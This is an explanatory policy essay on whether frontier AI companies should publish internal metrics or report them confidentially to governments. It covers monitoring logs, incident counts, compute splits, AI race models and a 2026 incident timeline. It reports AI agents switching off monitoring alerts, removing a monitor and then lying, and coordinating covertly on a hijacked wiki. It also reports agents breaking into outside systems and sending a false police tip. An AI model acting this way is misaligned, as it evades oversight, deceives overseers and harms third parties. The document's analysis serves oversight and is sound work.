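# Public disclosure or confidential government reporting of frontier AI metrics

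## What do frontier AI companies know that outsiders do not?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They publish a good deal about the models they sell, including test scores and descriptions of safety checks, but much less about what happens inside the company, such as how often a model acts against instructions while doing the company's own work, or how much of the research behind the next model an AI system now carries out. Policy specialists disagree about whether such figures should go to the public, a government body bound to secrecy, or an independent organisation that releases only pooled results.

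### What a company can observe

Much of the gap in knowledge comes from internal deployment, a company's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that the most advanced systems would exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some would never be released. They reasoned that AI researchers are the scarcest labour in the industry, and that a model able to do their work helps its owner build the next model. The owner may therefore gain more by keeping the model than by selling access to it.

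In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held an expert workshop on the automation of AI research. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, found that frontier companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. Until release, only the company's staff and people they invite can observe the model at work.

Staff mostly see logs. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes two sources of them. During training, staff track warning flags for misbehaviour from step to step and use them to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause the run. OpenAI also monitors models on real internal tasks, including some research tasks that give the model wide access to tools, computing power and the company's own infrastructure.

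A company finds most of its misalignment incidents in such logs. These are real events in which an AI system acted against its developer's or user's intentions, whether or not harm followed. An event that could have caused harm but did not is a near miss. Outsiders may notice incidents that affect them, but other incidents leave no trace outside the company. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) had weakened or switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no affected outside party. Without the disclosure, outsiders probably would not have learned of the episode.

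A company also knows how much of its computing power, or compute, goes to training, to experiments, to agents that serve its own staff, and to paying customers. This split helps in judging AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produce new AI systems. If compute for internal agents grows faster than compute for customers, AI may be taking over more of the research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes fourteen metrics of this kind, judges that companies probably track compute closely, since large training runs need months of planning and reserved hardware. In 2024, many frontier companies stopped publishing how much compute they used for their models' initial training. Outsiders can estimate compute from spending, but such an estimate does not reveal the finer split.

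CSET also listed less numerical signs: the size of the tasks that staff hand over to AI, the gap between the best internal model and the best public one, and researchers' own impressions. Outsiders depend almost entirely on voluntary releases for all of this, and CSET called those releases patchy. Companies often have little reason to spend money on collecting the data, and when they do collect it, publishing the details could help a competitor. They may also prefer to release figures that support a story investors will like.

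AI companies do not know everything about their own models, though. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed four incidents from that June, three of which it had discovered only in August or September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a Romanian news report that drew on *Fortune*. The company has logs that outsiders lack, but its staff and monitors may not yet have found all the incidents recorded in them.

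### Event reports and metrics

Information about incidents comes in two forms, event reports and metrics. An event report describes when one incident happened, how it unfolded and, if known, what caused it. A metric, or indicator, is a figure tracked over time to show the state of a company's AI systems, research or safeguards. Chan and colleagues propose using both to track attempts by AI systems to subvert research. For each incident, the company would record what the system attempted, when and in what setting, how staff detected it, how severe it was and why it seems to have happened. The metric would be the number and severity of the recorded incidents.

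Published incident reports cannot serve as a metric of how often incidents happen. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI released a voluntary scheme for disclosing incidents, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports. The Singapore broadcaster CNA reported in *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* that the company had cautioned that the six described individual cases, were no evidence of how often misalignment occurs, and did not cover every case it knew of. By October the page listed 19 incidents. Dividing 19 by the number of months gives the rate at which OpenAI finds, investigates and chooses to publish incidents, which could be quite different from the rate at which they happen.

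Publishing an event report early may expose a weakness that the company has not yet repaired, or identify an outside organisation that does not yet know it was affected. The report may also contain errors if investigators are still unsure of the cause. But delay leaves other people uninformed. OpenAI handles this by sorting cases by how much work they need. It aims to publish those that are ready within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, and it set no fixed timetable for complex ones. Event reports are useful to outsiders partly because the affected party can sometimes check them. CNA noted that OpenAI acknowledged some of its 2026 incidents only after third parties had made them public.

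A metric usually reveals less about any single fault, but it is much harder to interpret and check. For example, a company might count 40 misalignment incidents in one quarter and 60 in the next (these numbers are invented). If its agents carried out one million tasks in the first quarter and two million in the second, the rate fell from 40 to 30 incidents per million tasks even though the count rose by half.

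The count also depends on how well the company looks:

incidents found = incidents that occurred × share that the monitors catch

If 80 incidents occur every quarter, monitors that catch 50% of them will produce a count of 40, and monitors that catch 75% will produce a count of 60. A company that improved its monitoring but changed nothing else would therefore report more incidents, and one that stopped monitoring would report fewer. Chan and colleagues warned that the observed count could fall well below the true one because AI systems may try to evade detection. OpenAI acknowledged that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare models.

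The company in the example could also report 60 incidents or six from the same logs, depending on the definition it chose. OpenAI's definition of misalignment covers any behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. In October 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, published a narrower definition of a "control incident", which The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reproduced. It covers only significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A model that hides a small mistake from a user clearly meets OpenAI's definition but may well not meet the agencies' one. In a real case from 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*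 pointed out that the episode fitted neither the security breaches nor the serious harms for which a European code of practice sets reporting deadlines.

### The channels

Public disclosure makes information available to everyone, including competitors. Confidential reporting gives it to a government body that is legally barred from releasing it or exempt from having to. In third-party aggregation, an independent body collects data from several companies and publishes only pooled or unattributed results. Companies can also share data privately with an auditor or one another. The table shows the usual form of each channel, but specific laws and contracts may differ.

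| Channel | Who receives the data | Detail | Company's name | How soon | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public disclosure | Everyone | Often a summary | Visible to all | Days to many months after discovery | Compare companies, criticise, change supplier, press for new laws |
| Confidential reporting | A government body | Up to full incident records | Visible to the government | By a deadline in law or by agreement | Question the company, warn other agencies and, with legal power, order changes |
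| Third-party aggregation | An independent body, then the public | Records for the body, totals for the public | Absent from the published results | After the body has gathered and reconciled all the data | Follow the trend across the industry |
| Sharing with an auditor | An outside examiner under contract | Whatever the contract opens up | Visible to the auditor | During the audit | Recount the incidents and test the company's claims |
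| Sharing with rivals | Other frontier companies | A technical account of the fault | Usually visible to the rivals | Potentially at once | Look for the same fault in their own systems |

Some channels for private reporting already exist. US companies can share information confidentially with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, under voluntary partnerships, and CSET noted that the government could use existing powers such as the Defense Production Act to compel private reporting. OpenAI has been working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Constantin (2026) reported in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* that OpenAI confirmed safety talks with its rivals Anthropic and Google in September 2026, though such talks do not necessarily involve exchanging incident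 data.

The channels can also overlap. In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and, after the companies approved which non-public facts could appear, published an assessment of the industry. METR acted much like an auditor in the first stage and more like an aggregator in the last. Companies could ask METR to remove their names from facts about them, but others may still be able to work out which company is meant, especially with only four participants.

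Companies usually report less candidly and in less detail to a wider audience, though they face more outside checking and public pressure. A company with 60 incidents might publish the total and a paragraph of explanation. Journalists would compare the number with a competitor's, customers would ask questions, and the company would have a motive to choose a narrower definition next time. A government body could receive all 60 records in confidence, including the embarrassing ones, and could ask why the monitors missed a case for three months. If that body were a supervisor, meaning a public authority that examines firms continuously and can order changes, as bank supervisors do, it could also require a remedy, but the public would not know whether it had. An aggregator might announce that five companies had 210 incidents in total, but that figure would not show a rise of 30 at one company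 offset by a fall of 30 at another.

This is a tendency, and candour also depends on whether disclosure is compulsory. At the CSET workshop, some participants with government experience praised companies' willingness to share information with agencies informally. The report cautions that a strict legal duty could give company lawyers more say over what the company shares, even when the recipient keeps it secret. Legislators can try to offset this with a safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report promptly from some penalties or liability. A wide audience also has supporters inside the industry. OpenAI, in a passage Constantin quoted, wrote that decisions about AI development should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves".

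### Who needs the figures

Chan and colleagues gave examples of decisions for which legislators now lack data: whether to require reporting at all, whether to mandate a minimum of human involvement in AI research, and at what level of capability or automation a rule should start to apply. For most of these decisions, knowing the trend across the industry would help a lot, and the names of the companies matter less. Even so, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the US think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), first recommends that companies and industry bodies publicly share data on AI R&D automation.

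A supervisor needs details about individual companies rather than industry trends. To order one company to restrict an internal model, it must know which company, which model and what happened, preferably before the model has been in use for another quarter. The United States has no supervisor with this power over frontier AI, and a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public, as CNA explained in a separate article on US disclosure law.

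Customers decide whether to give an agent access to their own files and accounts, so they need figures that name the company. Even those figures would apply imperfectly to a customer's own use. OpenAI warned that its internal findings reflect how its own researchers work and may not hold in other settings. Investors want to know whether an incident will cost money. US securities rules already require publicly traded companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, but a near miss with no financial effect would not normally meet that test.

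Researchers outside the companies need more information than anyone except a supervisor or an auditor. They could do very little with the figure of 60 incidents alone. To find out whether misalignment is growing, they would also want the number of tasks, the definition used to count incidents, and some measure of how much the monitors miss.

Other governments may also want to know how far a foreign company has automated its research before they agree to limit their own firms. A confidential report to Washington would not help Beijing, and Beijing would have little reason to trust a published report that it could not check. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, IFP recommended that US intelligence agencies improve their collection and analysis on foreign AI development. It also recommended faster work on technology for verifying agreements between parties that distrust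 each other.

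## What harm could publication do?

The case for secrecy is much stronger for some metrics than for others. Chan and colleagues rated the sensitivity of each of their fourteen metrics by how strong they think the reasons are for limiting who sees that metric.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on tests of AI research tasks | Low | Companies with strong results will publish them to attract customers and staff, though they may leave out weak ones |
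| Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Low to moderate | A clear win for mixed teams could undercut marketing claims about agents; a clear win for AI alone could alarm the public |
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that the company's monitors catch | Low to moderate | A breakdown by type of attack could reveal specific gaps |
| Scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Low to moderate | Several companies already publish these, but bad scores could reflect poorly on their products |
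| Yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Low to moderate | Lagging companies may not want to reveal their position |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Low | The answers are subjective and of little use to competitors |
| Extent of AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Shows how the company makes decisions and what its strategy is |
| How researchers divide their time | Low to moderate | Detailed categories could reveal priorities, and tracking software raises privacy concerns among staff |
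| Defects in AI-generated code and research | Moderate to high | Could reveal poor oversight and raise safety concerns |
| AI subversion incidents | Moderate to high | Could undermine confidence in products and reveal specific vulnerabilities |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Salaries could invite criticism and cause friction among staff; team objectives could reveal research strategy |
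| Distribution of compute across activities | High | Shows the company's resources relative to competitors and how productive its research is |
| Compute as a share of AI R&D spending | Moderate | Shows the basic structure of spending, but no techniques or capabilities |
| List of actions that AI systems may take, and the human approval each needs | Moderate to high | Could reveal security practices and vulnerabilities |

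These ratings are the researchers' judgments. A workshop and a survey informed the paper, but Chan and colleagues did not test whether publishing any of these figures had harmed a company. Several ratings also depend on how much detail is published. A company could state that its AI systems cannot change production code (the code that runs its live services) without approval, and reveal far less than it would by publishing a full list of their permissions.

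Chan and colleagues advise governments to set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. They name four promising candidates: AI use in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, the distribution of compute, and compute's share of spending. The choice reflects more than sensitivity, since they rated compute's share of spending only moderately sensitive and left out three metrics they rated higher. Effort probably explains part of it. Compute's share is simple accounting, while tracking defects takes more work than most of the other metrics, and outsiders can already estimate headcount from public sources such as LinkedIn.

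The table also mixes harm to companies with harm to the public. A published comparison that undercuts a company's marketing hurts the company but leaves its customers better informed, while an incident report that shows an attacker where a company's defences are weak may hurt everyone. A legislator could reasonably disregard the damage to marketing and still worry about helping attackers.

### Six possible harms

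A competitor would probably learn most from how a company divides its compute. If a company published figures showing that internal agents' share of its compute had risen from 10% to 30% in six months, rivals could infer that the agents had become useful enough to justify the cost, and could make the same shift without paying for the experiments behind it. Large training runs take months to plan, so a current breakdown might also reveal when the next model was due. A breakdown from two years ago would reveal much less. Many companies have said nothing about their training compute since 2024, which suggests that they value this secrecy but does not show how much they would lose without it.

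Governments have a similar worry about trade secrets. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), a state with a lead in AI may refuse to cooperate even on safety, in case the work helps its rival catch up. Pooling companies' figures would not fully solve this problem. A total for all American companies would hide each company's figure from the others, but Beijing could still learn from it how far the American industry had automated its research.

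Publication exposes security weaknesses mainly when it describes how incidents happened. An attacker can do almost nothing with a bare count of 60 incidents, but might learn a lot from an account of which monitor failed and on what kind of task. A company can usually wait to publish such details until it has fixed the fault. Waiting works less well if there is no known fix, or if other companies have the same fault and would look for it if they knew about it.

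Chan and colleagues expect that public knowledge of subversion attempts could make customers lose confidence in a company, but they give no example of customers leaving for this reason. Some of these losses would be a benefit of disclosure, because customers would be moving to safer products. Publication does harm when the figures mislead buyers. A company with better monitors will report more incidents than a competitor that has just as many, and it could lose customers as a result.

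The table does not list legal liability, though company lawyers would probably raise it early. A dated public record that a model kept exceeding its instructions could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew of the danger and carried on. Secrecy protects the company only partly, since US courts can order it to hand over internal records once a lawsuit is under way. Publication matters more to people who would otherwise never learn that they had a claim, and their gain should be counted alongside the company's loss.

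Publishing test questions can also make scores misleading. AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the internet, so published questions can end up in the training data. A model trained on the answers will score higher than its ability warrants. Chan and colleagues list this as a weakness of tests of research skill, and they warn that leaks could also make tests for misaligned behaviour less informative. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that someone could use a published set of questions about dangerous capabilities to train a model to have them. A company can avoid both problems by publishing the scores and withholding the questions, but outsiders then cannot check whether the test measures what the company claims.

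Finally, accurate figures can cause false alarm. A company might spend $600 million on compute for research, $300 million on staff and $100 million on everything else (these numbers are also invented). If chip prices rise by half and nothing else changes, compute's share of spending goes from 60% to 69%, or $900 million out of $1.3 billion. A newspaper could report the higher share as evidence that AI was replacing researchers, although the company had automated nothing.

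Published figures can also give false reassurance. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could take over most research tasks while progress still depended on one that only people could do, such as setting the direction of research. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the metrics.

Delay, summary and pooling reduce some of these harms much more than others. The table gives a rough assessment.

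| Harm | Delay | Summary | Pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of trade secrets | Helps a lot, as plans and techniques go out of date | Helps | Helps between companies, less between countries |
| Exposure of security weaknesses | Helps if the company can repair the fault in the meantime | Helps a lot | Helps a lot |
| Loss of customers | Mostly postpones the loss | Helps little, since customers react to the headline figure | Hides which company is responsible, but may cast suspicion on all of them |
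| Legal liability | Helps little | Helps somewhat | Helps somewhat, though a court can still demand the original records |
| Leakage of test material | Helps only if the company has stopped using the test | Solves the problem if the questions stay private | Adds nothing once the questions are private |
| Alarm based on misread figures | Does not help | Often makes it worse | Protects individual companies, but can hide the cause of a change |

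Protecting readers from misunderstanding conflicts with most of the other aims. Readers need context to interpret a count of incidents, such as the number of tasks and the definition of an incident (which may still be changing), but competitors and attackers can also learn a little more from that context. A company that publishes only a total protects its secrets but will be misunderstood, and it may then cite the misunderstanding as a reason to publish nothing.

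### Would rivals race harder?

Publication could also change how companies compete. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* warns that a developer might see from a rival's published test results that it was falling behind, and sacrifice safety to catch up.

This concern goes back at least to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. They modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down:

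score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When the maximum skill, µ, is high, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

For each of three levels of information, Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

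With no information, a team knows neither its own capability nor anyone else's. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

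With private information, each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams therefore take more risk. With public information, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1.

In an example with two teams, an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, both teams choose complete safety when they have no information. With private information, a team of capability 1.5 chooses a safety of 0.75, so if it wins, the risk of disaster is 25% whoever its rival is. With public information, the risk depends on the rival's capability. If the rival's capability is 1.4, the leading team cuts its safety to 0.1 to stay ahead, and the risk is 90%. If the rival's capability is 0.4, the leading team can take every precaution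 and still win, so the risk is zero.

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over all possible pairs or groups of teams:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The top row shows the result the paper is known for, that more information can raise the risk. But the middle row shows that public information can be safer than private information when enmity and µ are both low, as Armstrong and colleagues noted. In the bottom row, adding three teams raises the risk far more than publishing capabilities does.

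Secrecy cannot recreate the safest case, in which teams do not know even their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to that case, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that now tests its models throughout training knows much more. Publishing its figures would therefore move the industry from private towards public information, which the table shows can raise the risk, lower it or make almost no difference. Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to share information when µ and enmity are low and to keep it private when either is higher, but cautioned that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

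### How much does a small lead matter?

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with one that leaves room for luck. With two competitors, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the leader wins about 62% of the time if m is 5 and over 99% of the time if m is 50. The 2013 model corresponds to an infinite m.

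Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information was safer than private information unless decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead determines who wins, was high. Competitors who learn that they are far apart compete less, since the weaker one has little to gain from taking risks, but those who learn that they are close may cut safety drastically. If a small lead nearly guarantees victory, the danger from close races outweighs the benefit from unequal ones. In one set of simulations, public information became riskier when the decisiveness parameter, m, rose above about 6, the level at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time.

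They also relaxed the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. This is more realistic for AI, because a company in third place can have a serious incident too. The overall risk rose as the loser's precautions mattered more, because each competitor bore the full burden of its own precautions but received only part of the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a missile race during the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles and kept the true number secret. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

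The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had the opposite effect. It showed the world that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority in the American satellite programme, changed his approach. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations. The missile race also began with a false claim, so it better supports verified figures than voluntary ones.

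Whether the model supports publication today depends on how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expected decisiveness to be low in a new field with unpredictable results, and high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one. Frontier models are now largely improved versions of earlier models, which suggests high decisiveness, the more dangerous case. But several companies have stayed close for years, and no small lead has yet settled the race. No one has measured decisiveness for AI, and the companies' beliefs about it would matter as much as its true value.

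There is also little evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the basic fear, but its central findings came from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not committed to in advance. The race was short and simplified, and players who made unsafe choices put only themselves at risk. A real company would also have to consider regulators, its reputation and harm to others.

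### Agreeing to slow down

In these models, competitors choose how much safety to give up, but they cannot agree to slow down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can stop. As long as either firm keeps developing its technology, both face a constant or growing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm that stops still earns money from what it has already built. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does.

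More transparency would help the two firms here, because if each can see immediately when the other stops, neither will go beyond a certain point. When the news arrives late, the firm that stops falls behind while its rival continues to raise the risk for both. In one worked example, once the average delay exceeds 15 periods, both firms may keep racing until disaster occurs.

Faster news can also make things worse. Fudenberg and Koh then assumed that each firm is unsure whether its rival is rational or will never stop. Two rational firms might plan to stop on the same day, but each would be tempted to continue a little longer to check that the other had really stopped. The sooner the news arrives, the less time this check takes, so the temptation is stronger.

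In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival has about an 8% chance of being rational. A plan to stop together can work if news takes three periods to arrive on average. If the average delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, the plan fails and the firms always race to disaster. Below about 0.6 periods, a firm gains by stopping first and relying on a rational rival to follow. A modest improvement in transparency could therefore be worse than none. The example's numbers are illustrative, though, and nobody knows where real companies would fall.

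In *Import AI 468*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reported this drawback but still argued for transparency. He wrote that a slowdown would require companies to share information about their AI development, along with tools to verify both the information and the slowdown itself. He compared this to nuclear arms control.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a second paper by the same economists, contains the result closest to the question of internal metrics. It models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one version, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm that breaks a mutual slowdown build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes cheating more attractive.

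Disclosing internal capabilities, publicly or only to rivals, would shorten the delay. A confidential report to a government would shorten it only if the government told each company what the other was doing or itself punished the cheating.

### Does the argument apply to incidents?

These models concern how capable competitors are, how fast they are moving or whether they have stopped, and none includes published data on misalignment incidents. An incident rate is a different kind of information, and its effect on the race depends on what a rival concludes from it.

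The rival may conclude that the technology is more dangerous than it had thought. Unlike real companies, the firms in both papers by Fudenberg and Koh already know how the risk depends on their technology, so they would learn nothing about it from incident data. In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher risk lowers the limits on how far firms push the technology, and in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* it favours slowing down. If the same logic holds when companies learn about the risk as they go, bad news about a shared danger should slow the race. Reassuring news, such as a low incident count, could speed it up, which would be a serious mistake if the count was low because of weak monitoring.

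Alternatively, the rival may conclude that the other company is careless. Emery-Xu and colleagues assumed that an autocracy would mind a disaster less than a democracy would, and found that a democracy chose a lower level of safety when racing against an autocracy than against another democracy. By analogy, a company that took a competitor's incidents as a sign of corner-cutting might start to cut corners too. The effect of publication would depend a lot on whether the report described a problem with the technology in general or with one company's management.

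Incident reports can also reveal capability. If a report describes an agent that planned and completed a long, difficult series of unauthorised actions, competitors learn roughly what the internal model can do. They learn much less from an incident rate. The racing argument is therefore strongest against publishing current figures on compute and research automation, weaker against detailed incident reports, and weakest against incident rates.

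A company that publishes both the number of incidents and the incident rate can unintentionally reveal how heavily it relies on its agents. If it reports 60 incidents and a rate of 30 per million tasks, anyone can work out that its agents carried out two million tasks. The company could instead publish the rate and give the number of tasks as a range, such as one to five million, but researchers would then find it harder to tell whether a change in the rate was more than chance.

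## What have companies revealed when the choice was theirs?

In 2026, companies mostly decided for themselves whether to tell anyone that their models had misbehaved. Their announcements and outsiders' findings include enough dates to work out how long the news took to reach the people affected and the public.

Most of the dates in the table come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The dates for Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the Anthropic tests went back to April. The entry on the German wiki relies on Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Transluce, the research lab that found the Canadian case, searches public web records for traces of AI agents.

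| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | Whom it told first | When the public learned, and from whom | Days from event to public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI model uploaded a file during a test | October 2025 | Unclear | The public | 16 September 2026, from OpenAI | 320–350 |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | By 30 July | The organisations | 30 July, from Anthropic | Up to 120 |
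| A Google model hacked three companies during tests | May | By 18 September | Unclear | 18 September, from Google, after a *Wall Street Journal* inquiry | 110–140 |
| OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board | From mid-May | Weeks before September | Kept it quiet | Early September, from Reuters | About 110 |
| Agents tried to hack Canada's national archives | 28 May and 9 June | OpenAI has not confirmed that the agents were its own | Transluce, not a company, told the government on 28 September | 30 September, from Transluce | 125 from the first attempt |
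| An OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | August | The Australian government, 10 September | 24 September, from the prime minister | 98 |
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI | 3–5 |
| An Anthropic model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Late September | The police and the White House, in the week of 9 October | 9 October, from the police and Anthropic | 83 |

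In four of the eight cases, an affected party or an outsider made the news public first. In another, Google spoke only after a newspaper asked, and in another, the Philadelphia police issued a press release on the same day as Anthropic's report. Companies announced the other two first and unprompted. The eight are not a fair sample, because the table cannot include incidents that no company published and no outsider noticed.

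### Where the time went

A company first has to notice an incident, then tell whoever was affected, and then the public has to find out. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reports the timing of each step for the Medicare portal, a website with statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI identified the June incident in August, 44 to 74 days after it happened. It told the Australian government on 10 September, after another 10 to 40 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two weeks later.

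Anthropic took longer to notice the false police tip but was quicker to report it once it had. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about an unsolved murder, and the site marked the message as spam. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered the problem in late September, about ten weeks after the event, and told the police in the second week of October, the same week the public learned of it.

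In both cases the longest delay came before the company knew anything. If companies had been required to report within three days of discovery, Australia would have been told at least a week sooner, but the rule would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before that, because the three days start only once the company has looked.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed its own incident much sooner. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times, and in ten of the runs an agent acted against real targets on the internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI's security team spotted unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. But AISI had 122 runs to watch over four days, while Anthropic found its three break-ins by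 reviewing more than 141,000 past runs.

### Why OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki

DseWiki was a German-language site for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began using it to exchange messages about their tasks, and they eventually left about 17,000 posts. A moderator started deleting the pages in June.

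Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety non-profit Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, came across the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, they linked it to OpenAI because about half the usernames seemed to refer to the company, much of the traffic came from a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees had visited the site after the activity.

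OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks when it confirmed it on 5 September, after Reuters had published the story. It explained its silence in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. OpenAI said it had treated misalignment as a research question and reported it in papers and system cards (the documents that accompany a new model and describe its testing and known faults). It had treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident, so it contacted the victim at once and told the public the next day. OpenAI put the wiki in the first category, as an example of misalignment similar to ones it had already published.

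This explanation is coherent, and system cards are a reasonable place to tell researchers that agents sometimes use the internet in unintended ways. But they don't help the moderator of a German wiki who wants to know where thousands of strange pages came from. OpenAI conceded much of this in its statement, saying it needed standards for sharing misalignment incidents, not only its models' misaligned tendencies.

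The explanation also depends on OpenAI's own classification. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, described the wiki activity as a hacking attempt, and OpenAI disagreed. If Olejnik had classified the episode, it might have been recorded as a security incident, and the public might have heard about it in July or August.

Reuters reported that officials kept the matter secret while executives were dealing with the fallout from Hugging Face. This is less flattering than OpenAI's account but does not contradict it, since a company can sincerely classify an event as minor and also be relieved not to have to announce it. OpenAI denied a further claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

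OpenAI's quick disclosure of its models' role in the Hugging Face attack is limited evidence of openness, because the breach was already public and the victim was already looking for the culprit. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent before OpenAI traced the attack to its own models. By contrast, nobody was looking for the author of the wiki posts until late August.

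### The disclosure framework

Eleven days after admitting the wiki episode, OpenAI published the framework it had promised in its statement. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* notes that an incident can qualify even if it caused no harm and was not part of a wider pattern. The wiki episode would now seem to qualify easily as unapproved coordination.

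Any OpenAI employee can flag a possible incident. Safety and alignment teams investigate it, and senior leaders on those teams decide whether to publish a report. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* adds that OpenAI designed the process to publish reports even before the company can fully explain an incident.

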